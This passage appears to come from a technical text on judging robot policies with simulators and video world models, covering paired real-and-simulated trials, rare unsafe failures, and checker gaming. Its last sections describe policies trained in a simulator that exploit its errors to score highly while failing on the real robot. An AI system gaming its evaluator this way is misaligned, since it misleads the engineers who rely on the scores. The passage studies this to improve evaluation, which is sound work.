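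Real trials can correct the simulated success rates. *Physical AI* describes a method that runs a few trials both on the robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. It uses the paired trials to cancel the simulator's bias, like the control variates in the section on reinforcement learning. The method needs 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone. By the control-variate formula, that reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5 between the simulated and real results of individual trials. A simulator can therefore predict a policy's average success well and still predict individual runs poorly. The correction holds only for the policies and conditions in the paired trials, so engineers have to repeat those trials when either changes.

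None of these measures reveals much about rare failures. If one policy injures somebody once in 100 runs and another once in 1,000, their success rates differ by less than one percentage point. A difference that small hardly affects a correlation across policies whose success rates range from 10 to 90 percent. Real trials also help little, since 100 runs of the safer policy would show no injury 90 percent of the time.

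A simulator can still help engineers find such failures if they start from dangerous scenes. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes a search for unsafe behaviour in generated scenes containing hazards. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This confirms that the dangers are real but does not estimate how often they would arise. The search could also miss failures that involve delicate contact, which the model simulates poorly, or that take longer than its eight-second videos.

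### Policies optimized against the checker

Most of the policies in the video-model comparisons learned from human demonstrations. Unlike policies trained in the video model or selected by a search for their scores there, they had no opportunity to adapt to the model's errors.

Suppose nine ordinary policies succeed on the robot 10, 20, and so on up to 90 percent of the time, and a simulator predicts every rate exactly, so the correlation between simulated and real success rates is 1. A tenth policy, trained in the simulator, scores 100 percent there by exploiting an error but succeeds only 15 percent of the time on the robot. The correlation across all ten policies is still 0.58, but the policy that scores highest in the simulator is the second worst on the robot. Testing the first nine more often would not have revealed the problem.

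The correlation can fall even when no policy exploits an error, because a search leaves policies that are close in quality. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 across ordinary policies whose real values have a standard deviation of 1. The simulator's errors then have a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the real values on a shortlist have a standard deviation of only 0.2 and the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.52. Similarly, in the swarm results, the altered simulator could often separate different families of programs but not programs within a family.

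Engineers therefore have to include optimized policies in the comparison to find out whether a simulator can judge them. They can run the best policy from each of several separate searches on the robot and compare how much performance drops from simulation for these policies and for ordinary ones. If they then use the results to repair the simulator, as Kadian and colleagues did with sliding, they need new searches to test the repaired version, because the old policies were not optimized in it, where a search could exploit the remaining errors.
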